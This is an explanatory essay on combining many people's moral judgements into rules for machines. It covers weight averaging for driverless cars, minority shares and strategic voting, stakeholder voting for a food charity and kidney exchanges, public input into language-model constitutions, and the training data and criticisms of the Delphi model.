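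The theorem is correct, but it applies only to a single set of weights with random errors around it. No single set of weights could produce the 100 ballots above, because those people's priorities differ by more than random error. Before the theorem applies, averaging has already replaced the voters' disagreements with one imaginary voter who is sometimes unsure. In the crash with the extreme Ben, every common voting rule would save the pedestrians if applied to the three people's own preferences, but would save the passenger if applied to the summary model. How the weights are combined therefore matters more than which of these rules is used. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest that a mixture of several models might represent the voters more accurately, but acknowledge that their theory of voting rules would not cover it.

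### What the accuracy figures measure

The working system learned from 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 people. Noothigattu and colleagues tested it against a simulated vote among all those people, because they couldn't ask them about new dilemmas. Their software picked a voter at random, drew a ranking of the available outcomes from that voter's model, repeated this many times, and found the winner by the Borda count. Across 3,000 test dilemmas, the summary model chose the same outcome as the simulated vote 98.2 percent of the time when there were two options and 95.1 percent when there were ten.

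These figures show that averaging loses little compared with polling the models one by one. They do not measure whether the choices were morally right, and the test was not designed to do so. They also do not show that the system does what the people wanted, because the summary model and the simulated vote use the same estimated weights. If those weights misrepresent what most voters care about, both would make the same mistake and still agree.

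The estimates are likely to be poor, because each person gave only about 14 answers on average and the software had to learn 23 weights from them. Noothigattu and colleagues tested the learning step on simulated voters whose true weights they knew. With 20 voters, 10 features and five options, the software found the right collective winner 84.3 percent of the time after 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4 percent after 100. With 20 features, which is closer to the Moral Machine, 30 comparisons gave only 74.6 percent. But with 10 features and 30 comparisons, doubling the number of voters to 40 raised the figure from 84.3 to 89.3 percent, which suggests that random errors in individual models partly cancel out, as inconsistent answers do in a large crowd.

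*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a qualitative study of how people choose between kidney patients, takes the stricter view that an aggregate cannot represent a population if the models of its individual members are inaccurate. That seems too strong for random errors, but it is right when the models have the wrong form. A weighted sum cannot express a rule such as "count age only when the numbers are equal", and if many people think that way, averaging any number of weighted sums will not recover the rule.

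One remedy for the shortage of answers is to use everyone's answers when estimating one person's weights. Noothigattu and colleagues point to later work by Kim and colleagues, who did this by assuming that voters' weights come from a common distribution. Their method predicted the Moral Machine's comparisons better. The other remedy is to ask more questions. In a later system for allocating donated food, many voters answered as many as 100, and the models of those voters predicted about 90 percent of their comparisons.

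Collecting more answers would not settle which features to include. Noothigattu and colleagues ask whether sex and profession should affect who lives, and note that their features leave out probabilities and degrees of injury. The choice of features matters more because of the last step, in which the machine always picks the option with the highest score, however narrow the lead. If the average weight for a woman is slightly higher than for a man, the car will hit the man in every crash where nothing else differs. Yet when Bigman and Gray offered people the option of treating the sexes equally, nearly everyone chose it. A designer could remove sex from the features before the averaging starts, but would then be overruling the crowd's answers based on personal judgement or a different survey.

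### What happens to a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) showed in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* that when voters' weights are averaged, a group that makes up 30 percent of the voters gets its way in less than 30 percent of disagreements. They simplified the voters to two groups, a majority and a minority, and gave everyone within a group the same weights. They also gave every weight vector a length of 1, so nobody gains influence by having larger weights, as Ben did. The vectors can then differ only in direction, which represents the relative importance of the features.

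The angle between two vectors then measures disagreement. At 0° two groups have identical priorities, and at 180° they want the opposite in every case. If the dilemmas vary evenly in all directions, the groups disagree about a share of them equal to the angle divided by 180°. The share of disputed cases that the minority wins is also a ratio of angles:

minority's share = (angle between average and majority) / (angle between minority and majority)

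If the majority is at (1, 0) and a 30 percent minority is at 90° to it, at (0, 1), the weighted average is (0.7, 0.3), which points 23.2° away from the majority. The minority wins 23.2/90 of the disputed cases, or about 26 percent. At 150° apart, the average is only 18.8° from the majority, and the minority's share falls to about 12.5 percent. At 180°, it is zero. The minority's share shrinks as its disagreement with the majority grows, because adding two nearly opposite vectors mostly cancels the smaller one.

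Real groups are not uniform, and Feffer and colleagues say they assumed uniformity only to isolate the effect of averaging. If the same two groups instead voted on each dilemma separately, the minority would lose every disputed case. Averaging treats the minority better than that, though worse than the word "average" suggests.

### Answering strategically

Ben could also have lied about his more extreme weights. Suppose his true weights are the original (0.5, 1). He prefers to save the passenger and loses if he reports those weights, but he gets the outcome he wants if he claims (0.5, 4). He couldn't type in a weight, but he could get close to the same result by always clicking to save the passengers, whatever else was in the picture.

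Even when every vector has the same length, a group can gain by misreporting its direction. Feffer and colleagues proved that, whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that makes the average match the majority's true priorities exactly. In the 90° case, the majority does this by reporting priorities 25.4° away from its true ones, on the side opposite the minority. The minority's share then falls from 26 percent to zero.

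That is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own report. Feffer and colleagues showed that whenever such an equilibrium exists (leaving aside strategies that randomise), the majority wins every disputed case. For a 30 percent minority, one exists as long as the groups are less than about 155° apart. At wider angles none exists, so one group can always gain by changing its report. The limit is lower when the groups are closer in size. They also argue, informally, that members of a group need not conspire, because anyone who knows roughly where the average lies and how large the groups are has the same reason to exaggerate.

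The Moral Machine's visitors had little reason to do any of this, since no car was going to act on their answers. They would have a reason if a carmaker or regulator announced a vote on how cars should behave, and they could use the survey's published results to estimate the average.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found a similar weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method for training language models. People compare pairs of a model's outputs, and the developer trains the model towards what they prefer. The statistics closely resemble those of the voting algorithm. They proved that methods designed for people with differing preferences are not strategyproof, meaning that somebody can gain by answering dishonestly. In the worst case, one dishonest person among many can make the result almost arbitrarily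 bad. In their example, a person claims to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody, including him, and so pulls the system towards what he wants on other features.

### Medians and lotteries

A median resists exaggeration better than a mean does. The simplest version takes the median of each weight separately. Ana, Ben and Carl give weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.6 to each person saved, so the median is 0.6. Their extra weights for passengers are 0, 4 and −0.4, so the median is 0. The result is (0.6, 0), which saves the pedestrians. It would be the same if Ben claimed 400 instead of 4. According to earlier results that Feffer and colleagues cite, no single voter can gain by lying under this rule, though a group acting together sometimes can. A related rule, the geometric median, takes the point with the smallest total distance to all the voters' vectors, but it doesn't always prevent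 even a single voter from gaining by lying.

Using the median puts minorities at a disadvantage. When 70 percent of voters share the same weights, the median of every weight is the majority's, and the minority loses every disputed case even if everyone answers honestly. Feffer and colleagues consider the possibility that this makes the median worse than the average.

A lottery avoids both faults. The designer draws one voter at random and uses that person's weights for everyone. Voters have no reason to lie, because their answers count only if they are drawn, and then those answers decide the outcome. A 30 percent minority has a 30 percent chance of supplying the weights, so its expected share of disputed cases decided its way is also 30 percent. Economists call this rule random dictatorship. The Ethical Things fan already uses a similar rule, but its owner's settings limit who can be drawn.

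The objection to picking one person at random is that it leaves too much to chance. The economist Richard Zeckhauser doubted that one person's preferences should override many people's in what he called "momentous social decisions", and how cars behave in fatal crashes is plausibly such a decision. Somebody who would trust a colleague's judgement may not want to trust that of a stranger drawn from the whole population. If the designer draws once for a whole fleet, a man who dislikes fat people might set the rules for every car in it. Drawing again for each dilemma spreads the risk, but two identical crashes might then end differently, and the only explanation for the families would be the draw.

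### A fairer average

Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues at MIT and the Hasso Plattner Institute found in *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) that part of the minority's loss comes from the type of average. They compared the ordinary mean with the angular mean. With vectors of length 1, the ordinary mean points in the direction that minimises the average squared straight-line distance to the voters, while the angular mean minimises the average squared angle. When there are just two groups, the angular mean lies on the arc from the majority to the minority, at a fraction of the way equal to the minority's share of voters. With a 30 percent minority, it is 27° from the majority when the groups are 90° apart and 45° when they are 150° apart, so the minority wins 30 percent of disputed cases either way.

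For larger numbers of groups, Baharav and colleagues use a standard that counts all cases, disputed or not. In the long run, a group that makes up a share α of the voters should agree with the machine's ordering of at least a share α of all pairs of options. The ordinary mean often meets this standard. When two groups are 90° apart, the 30 percent minority agrees with it about 63 percent of the time, because the groups agree with each other on half the cases. At 150° the figure is 27 percent, just below the required 30 percent, and it falls to zero as the groups approach complete opposition.

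Baharav and colleagues proved that the angular mean always meets the standard if the options vary evenly in all directions. The main step shows that the angular mean never lies more than (1 − α) × 180° from any group. Two vectors agree on a share of pairs equal to 1 − (angle between them / 180°), so the angular mean agrees with every group on at least a share α of pairs. The angular mean has no formula, so software has to search for it, and the ordinary mean is usually a good starting point.

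They also tested it on real voters, including 137 from the Moral Machine, and it made almost no difference. The weight vectors of any two of those voters were 21° apart on average and at most 54°. The ordinary and angular means differed by a few hundredths of a degree, and every voter agreed with the result on at least about 81 percent of pairs. If these 137 people are typical, their similarity may also explain why the summary model matched the simulated vote so well, since averaging loses little when people already agree. High accuracy with such a crowd is weak evidence of how well averaging would work in a divided one.

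To test the methods under sharper disagreement, Baharav and colleagues kept only the two features that divided the voters most. On a scale where 1 means that every voter gets at least his proportional share, the Moral Machine voters scored 0.4 with the ordinary mean and 1.9 with the angular mean. In data on kidney patients, the scores were 0.3 and 3.3. The angular mean does better, but the standard is low when each voter counts as a separate group. One voter among 137 is due agreement on less than 1 percent of pairs, so a score of 1.9 means that at least one voter disagrees with the machine nearly 99 percent of the time. The theorem gives no larger guarantee to a minority whose members differ slightly from one another, although in practice a tight cluster of voters will pull the angular mean much as a uniform group does.

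The angular mean does not protect against strategic answers. In the 90° case, the majority can still cancel the minority's influence completely by claiming priorities about 39° away from its true ones, instead of 25°.

### Letting the models vote each time

A designer can also have every voter's model vote on each dilemma as it arises, instead of averaging the models beforehand. Noothigattu and colleagues rejected this as too slow for cars. But choosing between two options takes one multiplication per voter for each of the 23 features, or about 30 million in all, which a modern processor can do in well under a second. Speed is therefore a weaker reason for averaging than it seems, at least when there are few options.

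In the crash with the extreme Ben, a fresh vote would save the pedestrians. If each model casts one whole vote between two options, exaggerating also gains a voter nothing, because he can't do better than have his model vote as he would. But the minority does no better than under the median, because when two uniform groups vote on each dilemma separately, the smaller one loses whenever they disagree. The table compares the rules for a minority of 30 percent, assuming everyone answers honestly.

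| Rule | Minority's share of disputed cases, 90° apart | 150° apart | Can a voter gain by misreporting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean of the weights | 26 percent | 12.5 percent | Yes |
| Median of each weight | 0 | 0 | Not alone, but a group sometimes can |
| One voter drawn at random | 30 percent on average | 30 percent on average | No |
| Angular mean of the weights | 30 percent | 30 percent | Yes |
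| Fresh vote between two options | 0 | 0 | No |

With three or more options, designers can share influence among voters within a single decision. Proportional Sequential Borda, which Baharav and colleagues tested, builds a ranking from the top down. It places the Borda winner first, reduces each voter's influence according to how much they contributed to that win, and repeats the process for the next place. On the reduced Moral Machine data it scored 30, while the angular mean scored 1.9. But its rankings don't come from a fixed set of weights, so nobody could look up beforehand how much a passenger counts against a pedestrian.

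Proportionality also suits some decisions better than others. A charity that ranks ten recipients can give some of the places to one group of voters and the rest to another, but a car can carry out only one outcome. Baharav and colleagues point out that if two opposed groups face a choice between two options, any rule that always gives the same answer must leave one group with nothing. Influence over a car can be proportional only across many crashes, and it is shared among the voters, most of whom are not the people in the road. A proportional rule would also give prejudices influence according to how popular they are. If 30 percent of voters wanted cars to hit homeless people first, a perfectly proportional rule would let them win 30 percent of the disputed cases.

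### How much honesty costs

No rule in the table gives a minority its share, leaves nothing to chance and is safe from strategic answers all at once. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved a result that helps explain why such rules are hard to find. They measured a system by its total benefit to the people who gave feedback. With k such people, any method that never rewards dishonesty can, in the worst case, deliver as little as 1/k of the best achievable total. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem about elections. According to that theorem, if nobody can gain by lying, the rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. The first kind of rule does badly when everybody else wants the opposite, and the second when both options are poor. Drawing a voter at random is a lottery over rules of the first kind.

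The worst case may be rare, and a designer can accept a little dishonesty in exchange for better results. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that estimates each person's weights with a margin of error, takes the median of each weight across people, and picks the behaviour that does best under the least favourable weights within those margins. People gain less from lying as each person answers more questions. The result also gets closer to the best achievable total, provided there are also many people.

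The conditions fit a crowd of website visitors badly. One part of the bound on that loss grows with the number of people and shrinks only with the square root of the number of answers per person, so the bound guarantees nothing for 1.3 million people with 14 answers each. The method also assumes that the system can adjust its average performance on each feature separately. A car usually can't, because saving more passengers often means saving fewer pedestrians. A panel of a few dozen people who each answer hundreds of questions would come closer to meeting the first condition, but not the second.

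All these rules combine verdicts and discard the reasons for them. *Are You the A-hole?* (2026) proposes combining the reasons instead. It draws on a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. After 18 hours, a program takes the official verdict from the comment with the most upvotes, so an early or witty comment can beat a well-argued one. The proposed system explicitly represents the ethical considerations in people's justifications and the constraints on how they fit together, then derives a verdict from them. This could restore the explanation that averaging loses, though somebody still has to decide which considerations the system can represent.

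## Who gets to vote: users, stakeholders and public panels

Somebody has to decide who the voters are before any rule can combine their votes. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) describes three choices that every designer of a machine guided by other people's values has to make: whose views count (standing), how to find out what those people think (measurement), and how to combine their views (aggregation). Baum argues that a designer cannot leave these choices to the crowd, because a vote on who may vote also needs voters. In the United States, for instance, women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

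### How each choice changes the result

Suppose a driverless car learns how fast to drive. Driving faster saves time for the people inside, while driving efficiently benefits almost everybody else by reducing pollution. A car that learns only from its occupants will tend to drive fast, because nobody else's views count. Baum cites a finding by Mersky and Samaras that a car's programming can change its energy efficiency per mile by 13 percent, which would have a large total effect across all the world's cars.

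Some of those affected, such as animals and people not yet born, cannot vote. Baum gives the example of a robot that manages livestock. If it learns only from humans, it could continue the cruelty of factory farming or make it worse. A designer who wants to include the animals has to choose somebody to speak for them, an approach Baum calls measurement by proxy.

How voters' views are measured matters even when the list of voters is fixed. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. Software that recorded her driving would learn to speed, while software that gave her a questionnaire would learn to save energy, and either result could be defended as her real view. He also cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount the future, meaning how much less they value a gain because it comes later. Estimates ran from −6 percent, at which future gains count for more than present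 ones, to infinity, at which they count for nothing. Much of that spread seems to come from differences in how researchers measured the rate.

Even when a designer has settled who votes and what each voter thinks, the group may have no collective view. Suppose one person ranks three options A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever option the machine chooses, a majority would prefer another. The Marquis de Condorcet described this case in 1785. Considering how strongly people feel could break the cycle, but the designer would then need a way to compare strength of feeling between people, and some people hold values they refuse to trade for anything.

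A system can also aggregate views without a planned vote. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the Twitter users who talked to it, so those who wrote the most had the most influence, and a vocal minority taught it obscenities. Baum thinks one vote per person might have worked better. But it would not stop people from manipulating society's values to bias the machines that learn from them, a risk Baum (2024) warns of in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*.

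### A food charity

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) let the people involved in a real service design its algorithm. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity. When a shop or other donor calls with surplus food, a dispatcher chooses an organisation to receive it, such as a food pantry, and a volunteer drives it there. On a busy day each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations and often chose whatever was convenient. As a result, 20 percent of the recipient organisations got 70 percent of the donations. Sending more food to poor areas would be fairer but could mean longer drives, since many donors are in wealthier areas.

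Lee and colleagues gave a say to stakeholders, the people and organisations that a decision affects or that help carry it out. They recruited all three charity staff who oversaw the matching, eight people from recipient organisations, six donors and six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one). Everyone except the staff had answered an email to the charity's contacts. All but one were white, and of the 16 who filled in a questionnaire, 14 had a degree.

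The people who eat the food had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients seldom know how the food reaches them, so they could not easily weigh the effects on everyone else, and that the charity did not have their contact details. Staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them as proxies. A pantry worker may know her clients well, but she also has her own interests, such as convenient delivery times. Limited knowledge would also be a reason to exclude volunteer drivers, who don't see every side of the work either.

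Participants built models of their own views over three sessions. In the first, each answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation. The descriptions covered travel time, the size of the organisation, poverty, the date of the last donation and a few other factors. Software learned weights from the answers, using the same kind of model that Noothigattu and colleagues had used for driverless cars. In the second session, participants wrote their own scoring rule, which gave points for each factor, and tried it on a few cases. Thirteen then answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain the learned model. In the third session, participants saw both models as graphs, without being told which was which, along with every test case in which the models' choices differed from each other or from the participant's own.

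Of the 15 people who reached this stage, ten decided that the learned model represented them better and five preferred their written rule. Lee and colleagues tested the models of 14 of these people on 50 new questions. On average, the learned models correctly predicted 83 percent of a person's answers and the written rules 78 percent. The learned models' accuracy ranged from 56 to 94 percent, and half of them reached 90 percent.

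Not everyone chose the model that best predicted their answers. The director of a shelter and food pantry kept his written rule, which predicted 76 percent of his answers, over a learned model that predicted 90 percent. He thought that policy should rest on principles, and he trusted his rule more than his answers to particular cases. The questions made a member of the charity's staff think of daily problems such as travel time, whereas the rule she wrote favoured poor areas. She chose the learned model because she thought it was closer to what mattered in practice. If Lee and colleagues had used only one method, their choice of method would have determined which priorities counted as hers in the vote, and they would not have known it.

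When a donation comes in, each person's model ranks all the eligible organisations, and a Borda count combines the rankings. The votes carry different weights because all but one participant thought influence should depend on a person's role. Lee and colleagues averaged the shares that participants proposed for each group and divided each share equally among that group's members.

| Group | Models | Votes out of 100 | Votes per model |
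|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 3 | 46 | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24 | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 11 | 1.8 |

A member of staff therefore has about five times the influence of somebody from a recipient organisation, and more than eight times that of a donor. Participants favoured the staff because staff run the service and know all of it. Even the donors ranked donors last or joint last, because donors have no further role once the food has been collected. These reasons seem sensible, but only people who already had standing could propose the shares, so no client could ask for one.

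The software shows the dispatcher the twelve highest-ranked organisations, with their scores and how each group ranked them. The dispatcher makes the final choice, and nearly all the participants were glad about that. One staff member said a computer would never know that somebody at a certain place loves peaches and makes peach pies.

Participants said that the charity's willingness to include several groups made them trust it and the algorithm more. Some called the Borda count democratic, but three struggled to think of an alternative, so we can infer little from their approval about whether another rule would have suited them as well. One volunteer had a more mixed reaction. She trusted the charity less after seeing that the staff gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food, which mattered most to her. She also wondered whether the others had put as much thought into their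 models as she had.

Lee and colleagues then ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 when one gets them all. The index fell from 68 under the dispatchers to 42 under the algorithm. The share of donations going to the half of the organisations that received least rose from about 5 percent to about 20 percent, and the typical donation travelled 5.5 miles instead of 6.15. These are good results for a simulation, but a rule written by the staff alone might have done as well. Lee and colleagues compared the algorithm only with busy dispatchers and with random choice, so the results do not show that voting produced the improvement.

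### Strangers and kidneys

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, consulted people with no stake in the outcome. A kidney exchange serves patients who have a willing donor whose kidney they cannot use. Two such patients can swap donors if each donor suits the other patient, and exchanges can also involve more than two pairs. Software searches for the set of swaps that gives kidneys to the most patients, but several sets may help the same number. For example, if one pair could swap with either of two others, one of those two must miss out, and standard software has no principled way to choose which.

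The researchers first asked 100 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to name features of patients that a policy morally ought to consider, and features that it ought not to. Age came up most often, perhaps partly because the instructions mentioned it as an example, followed by habits that affect health and then general health. The researchers used these three features to build eight patient profiles. Each patient was 30 or 70, had drunk rarely or heavily before diagnosis, and was either otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Another 289 workers chose who should get the only kidney in all 28 pairs of profiles.

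To turn the answers into weights, Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each profile i a score p so that

P(i chosen over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

The 30-year-old who drank rarely and was otherwise healthy won 94 percent of comparisons and scored 1. The 70-year-old who drank heavily and had a history of cancer won 6.4 percent and scored 0.0028.

If 90 percent of people choose one patient over another, the formula makes the first patient's score nine times the second's, because 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. The ratio reflects how many people choose the same patient, even if they all think the difference is small. If everybody considered a 30-year-old's claim very slightly stronger than a 31-year-old's, all of them would choose the younger patient, and the ratio would be infinite. If the study's scores measured how much people value saving each patient, one patient with the top profile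 would be worth about 360 with the bottom one, and few of the workers can have believed that.

Freedman and colleagues had never asked whether it was better to save, say, two patients of one kind or three of another, so they used the scores only to break ties. Their algorithm first finds the largest number of patients that any set of swaps can help. It then searches the sets that help that many and picks the one with the highest total score.

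The researchers simulated five years of daily matching. About 62 percent of pairs found a match with or without the scores. Every profile had about the same chance without the scores, but when the scores were used, patients with the top profile found a match nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Almost all of the change affected pairs whose blood types are hard to match, such as those with a type O patient. When the researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, the matches hardly changed. Misreading the size of the scores therefore does little harm when they only break ties, but the same mistake could cause deaths in an algorithm that could trade one patient's life against several others'.

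Committees in existing exchanges often set the weights in an ad hoc way, so using a crowd would at least be more open. Freedman and colleagues still do not want anyone to use their weights on real patients. They say that their workers may not represent the public, and that patients, donors and surgeons should take part, with expert advice on matters such as the outlook for a patient whose skin cancer is in remission. They add that the right mix of people is not obvious, because medical training is little help in judging how much it matters that a patient has small children.

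### What a comparison doesn't show

The kidney profiles left out whether a patient has dependents, because only 18 of the 100 workers named it as something to consider. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, where interviewers could raise features that people had not mentioned, 12 of 20 Americans thought dependents were relevant. The samples are small and different, but people do fail to mention some of the things they care about.

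In the interviews, three participants cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many, whereas a weighted sum counts a second dependent as much as the first. Two thought dependents mattered only if the children were young, or if the patient was young, which suggested that the children were too. Another first compared the years of life a transplant would add, and considered dependents only if those were close. Half of the 20 participants used cut-offs or similar adjustments for at least one feature. Six were unsure of some of their judgements, and some said more information might change them.

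Each of these people was balancing several values before any vote could take place. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum (not the Baum who wrote about the three choices) and Slavkovik distinguish moral aggregation, which combines values, from social aggregation, which manages disagreement about values. A machine that polls a crowd depends on both kinds of aggregation.

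Such models also go out of date. Keswani and colleagues held repeated sessions on kidney patients and found that the models' error rates were 5 to 16 percent higher for participants whose answers and apparent priorities were unstable than for stable participants. Errors for the unstable group grew over time.

### Rules for language models

Two developers of language models have asked the public what rules their models should follow. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to help draft a constitution, a list of principles that Anthropic uses in training. The sample roughly reflected the adult population in age, sex, income and region. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people agree or disagree with short statements and add their own for others to vote on.

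Polis sorts people with similar voting records into groups, and the organisers favoured statements that had support in every group. They scored each statement by multiplying the groups' levels of agreement. If 90 percent of one group and 20 percent of another agree with a statement, it scores 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A statement that 60 percent of each group accepts scores 0.36 and ranks higher, however large the first group is. This protects a minority better than averaging does, but the minority can only block statements, not get its own selected without support from other groups. Questions that divide people tend to drop out, although developers most need guidance on them.

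About half of the resulting principles overlapped with those Anthropic had written. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's list, and reported that it was about as capable as a comparable model trained on the company's list and showed less social bias. The company later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. In 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in various countries to compare possible replies to contested questions, and checked their preferences against its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The participants mostly agreed with the Model Spec. Where they disagreed, OpenAI made some changes and declined others.

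Both companies chose the participants and the starting material, decided how to turn the answers into rules, and kept the final say. The public had more influence over these models than it would have had otherwise, but the companies could withdraw that influence.

### Polling and deliberation

In deliberation, people give and hear reasons and have time to change their minds. But participants on Polis cannot reply to one another, and the kidney survey allowed even less discussion. Its workers took seven minutes on average to make 28 choices about who should get a kidney, and the fastest took a minute and a half, about three seconds a choice.

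Giving reasons changes some people's answers. Four of the 20 people in the kidney interviews changed their opinion of a feature while explaining it. At the food charity, one volunteer had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, but decided while writing a rule that size should not matter. A quick poll would have recorded the earlier answers. Seeing other people's models also made one member of staff doubt her assumption that volunteers cared a great deal about travel time. She began to suspect that she had been hearing mainly from those who complained.

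It is less clear that people need to deliberate in a group. Baum doubts that group discussion reliably improves moral views, because groups are prone to groupthink and to favouring their own members, and because people working largely alone produced much of the best moral philosophy. The food project doesn't contradict him, since its participants did most of their thinking in individual sessions and only five attended the single group workshop.

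People drop out of both kinds of reflection. Eight of the charity's 23 participants left before the end, including four of the six donors. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks in Keswani and colleagues' study, 132 completed all five sessions. Those who stay probably have more free time or more interest in the subject, so a panel that starts out representative may not finish that way. A poll of a few minutes loses fewer people, and the kidney survey paid its 289 workers only a dollar each. Designers could combine the two methods. Deliberation would probably help most at the start, when people decide which features or principles to consider, because later comparisons cannot restore a feature that the designer has left out.

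### Advisers who resemble the owner

The owner of the Ethical Things fan uses dials to choose the background of the person who advises it, whereas a representative sample would include people from many backgrounds. Choosing an adviser this way is reasonable for some decisions. If a coffee machine has to decide whether to serve a man with a weak heart, he bears most of the consequences, and someone who shares his outlook may speak for him better than the average of a thousand strangers. But the fan owner's guests also feel the heat, and they cannot set the dials. Similarly, a car that learns only from its occupants affects people outside it who have no say in what it learns.

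The owner also loses the chance to be corrected. Six participants in the food project valued how it widened the assumptions behind the algorithm, and someone who ran a service for one neighbourhood could learn that others saw the same facts differently. In the kidney interviews, some people worried about their own biases, for example that being parents made them favour patients with children, and an adviser chosen for being a parent might well have the same bias.

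In return, the owner may not get an adviser who thinks like him. Among visitors to the Moral Machine, age, sex, education and religion made little difference to people's answers. If the same is true of household dilemmas, using the dials to change who the adviser is will have little effect on what he decides.

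## Trained models in place of voters

Because a live crowd is too slow for a car and too expensive for most devices, designers often replace it with software that has learned from people's earlier answers. In 2017 the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer and colleagues suggested modelling many people's moral values and letting the models vote on the options. *Learning Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility and Blame* (2018) describes their paper as a high-level overview of strategies, so it did not present a working system. According to *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, the main difficulty is describing dilemmas in terms general enough to cover those that nobody has judged. The suggested terms come from psychology: harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

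The voting algorithm for driverless cars follows this plan closely, since it learns separate weights for each voter and then averages them. A developer can also train a single model on everyone's answers, without modeling each voter separately.

### What Delphi learned from

Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021, is a trained model that gives a short verdict, such as "it's rude", on a situation the user types in. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, describe building it from a language model with 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) that already answered common-sense questions. They trained this model further on 1.7 million moral judgements about everyday life, most of which came from an earlier dataset in which crowd workers had written rules of thumb.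 Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, report that many of the situations came from Reddit and that, where the datasets gave demographic details, the workers were overwhelmingly white Americans.

Software generated some of the 1.7 million moral judgments, so people did not decide each one separately. For example, it turned the rule "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into its opposite, "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", and paired that with the answer "no, it is kind". One of the smaller datasets recorded whether social media posts were offensive. Jiang and colleagues converted those labels into verdicts on posting such things, although the workers who supplied the labels had not been asked a general question about right and wrong.

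Training adjusts the model so that it gives a high probability to the judgement j that a worker gave of a situation s. The usual method, which Talat and colleagues presume Delphi's developers used, minimises

−Σ log p(j | s)

over all the pairs in the data. Suppose 70 percent of workers call something rude and 30 percent call it okay. The sum is smallest when the model gives "rude" a probability of 0.7, so a perfectly trained model would contain a fair record of the poll. But a user who sees only the likeliest answer gets "rude" every time, and the minority disappears just as it does in a majority vote.

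### Tests and failures

On 1,000 situations held back from training, crowd workers found 92.8 percent of Delphi's verdicts plausible, with three workers checking each verdict and the majority deciding. This is easier than predicting what a worker would have said unprompted, because a person can find a verdict plausible without sharing it. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, scored 79.5 percent when given no examples. Delphi had an advantage because it had trained on judgements from the same collection.

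A few added words could reverse Delphi's verdict. Its answer for killing a bear was "it's wrong", but killing one to save a child was "okay", and killing one to please a child was wrong.

Delphi scored 86.9 percent after training on only 0.1 percent of the examples, at most about 1,700 of the workers' judgements. Training on the full set raised the score to 93.2 percent, so the remaining judgements added only about six percentage points. The original language model had apparently learned much of what it needed from ordinary text, so Delphi's decisions also depended on writers who were not voting on anything.

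Visitors to the website soon found bad answers. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi classed spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as acceptable, but spending $15 billion as unacceptable. Users could also easily get racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts from it. The site's operators added a disclaimer within days and later made visitors tick three boxes before asking a question.

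Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi for prejudice with about 8,000 statements that combined a human right with a group of people, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi wrongly rejected 1.3 percent of all the statements and 6.1 percent of those about groups defined by wealth or class. Poor and homeless people were among the worst affected. When the statements said that people *should* have the right, the overall error rate fell to 0.2 percent. Some of the errors may therefore reflect how the world treats poor people rather than a judgment about how it should treat them. Delphi also classed eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there consider it offensive.

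### The critics and the reply

Talat and colleagues think better accuracy would not solve the problem. Some of their objections concern the data. Delphi's verdict on drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "it's bad", which is sensible health advice but hardly a moral judgement. Their main objection is that Delphi's developers called it a model of descriptive ethics, a record of what people think, but it gave users verdicts on what is right. Delphi's output was "it's wrong", whereas a psychologist surveying opinion would report that most respondents disapprove.

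Talat and colleagues also object to treating the average opinion as the correct one. Prejudice against Roma people is widespread in Europe, and a model trained on the majority's views there could repeat it. People change such norms by arguing about them, but nobody can argue with a model that gives a verdict without reasons. The researchers call this "populism without democracy".

In their 2025 account, Jiang and colleagues concede part of this. They write that Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's daily decisions, and that they do not necessarily endorse the judgements in its training data. Their defence draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that one could collect many moral judgements and look for patterns to find the principles behind them. Rawls later added that principles of justice must also correct common prejudices. Jiang and colleagues accept that Delphi only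 learns from people's judgements, and they try two ways of adding the correction.

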